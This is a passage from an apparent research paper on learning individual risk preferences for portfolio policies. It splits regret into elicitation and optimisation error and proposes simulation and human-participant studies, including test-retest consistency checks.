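$$\rho^*(\hat\pi)-\rho^*(\pi^*)=\underbrace{\rho^*(\pi_e)-\rho^*(\pi^*)}_{\text{elicitation error}}+\underbrace{\rho^*(\hat\pi)-\rho^*(\pi_e)}_{\text{optimisation error}}.$$

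Of the two errors, only the optimisation error can be negative, so it can cancel the elicitation error. Suppose the client minimises CVaR but the first stage returns VaR, and the best policy for VaR gives an elicitation error of 153. If poor training happens to produce the policy that always loses 12, the optimisation error is −153 and the total regret is zero. Better training could then raise the regret to 153. Reporting only the total would hide both the wrong risk measure and the poor training.

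In a large problem nobody knows $\pi^*$ or $\pi_e$ exactly, but researchers can approximate the split by training one policy on the true objective and one on the elicited objective, with the same algorithm, the same amount of computation and several random starts. The difference between the two policies' scores on the true objective estimates how much the elicitation error lowers performance for that optimiser. The split matters more as designs add components. For example, the *LLM-based Personalized Portfolio Recommender* (2025) combines a conversation with a language model, a behavioural model of risk tolerance and a portfolio policy trained with PPO, and a poor recommendation could come from any of these.

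The simulated clients should include some whose true objective is missing from the candidate set and some whose errors depend on the order of the options or earlier answers. Every policy should have the same position limits. Without limits, a distortion riskmetric may have no best policy. A simulated market can provide 100,000 independent paths, enough to measure the tail precisely. Running all the policies on the same paths reduces the noise in comparisons between them. Historical prices are useful for checking that the results don't depend on the simulator.

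Real people could then choose between the results. After the elicitation session, each participant would see the outcome distributions of their own policy, the default policy and a policy trained for another participant. The distributions would be unlabelled and in random order, with enough detail about the worst cases to distinguish VaR from CVaR. Comparing the participant's own policy with the other participant's is the most informative test, because the same optimiser produced both. If people don't prefer their own, the first stage has learned nothing specific to the individual that affects the outcome. If 60% of participants do prefer their own, the study would need about 200 people, each making one choice, to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% significance level.

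Besides asking which policy a participant prefers, researchers could ask what guaranteed payment would persuade them to accept the other one. The payment measures, in money, how much more they value the policy they prefer. One randomly selected choice should have real consequences, since people tend to claim more tolerance for risk when the stakes are hypothetical.

Participants should answer some of the same questions again some weeks later. If someone follows a fixed objective with probability $p$ on each question and the errors are independent, their two answers to a question will agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. Agreement of 82% implies a $p$ of 90%, and agreement of 58% implies 70%. This $p$ is an upper limit on how well any fixed objective could predict the person's choices, so researchers can use it to avoid blaming the program for inconsistent answers. Agreement will also fall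 if the person's attitude has changed between sessions, so a participant who preferred their own policy the first time should compare the same distributions again.

The second session should also use a different kind of question. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* argues that some ways of eliciting risk attitudes are much more reliable and valid than others. It also finds that unreliable judgements and preferences that vary between domains, which are general problems in learning preferences, are particularly acute for risk. A choice between two outcome distributions is much like the elicitation questions, so a pipeline could pass that test by learning how people respond to tables of losses. Participants could instead watch a policy's wealth rise and fall over a simulated year and decide at several points whether to keep the policy. This would also show whether they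 object to a policy that behaves as if risk neutral after a bad start, which a table of final losses can't show.
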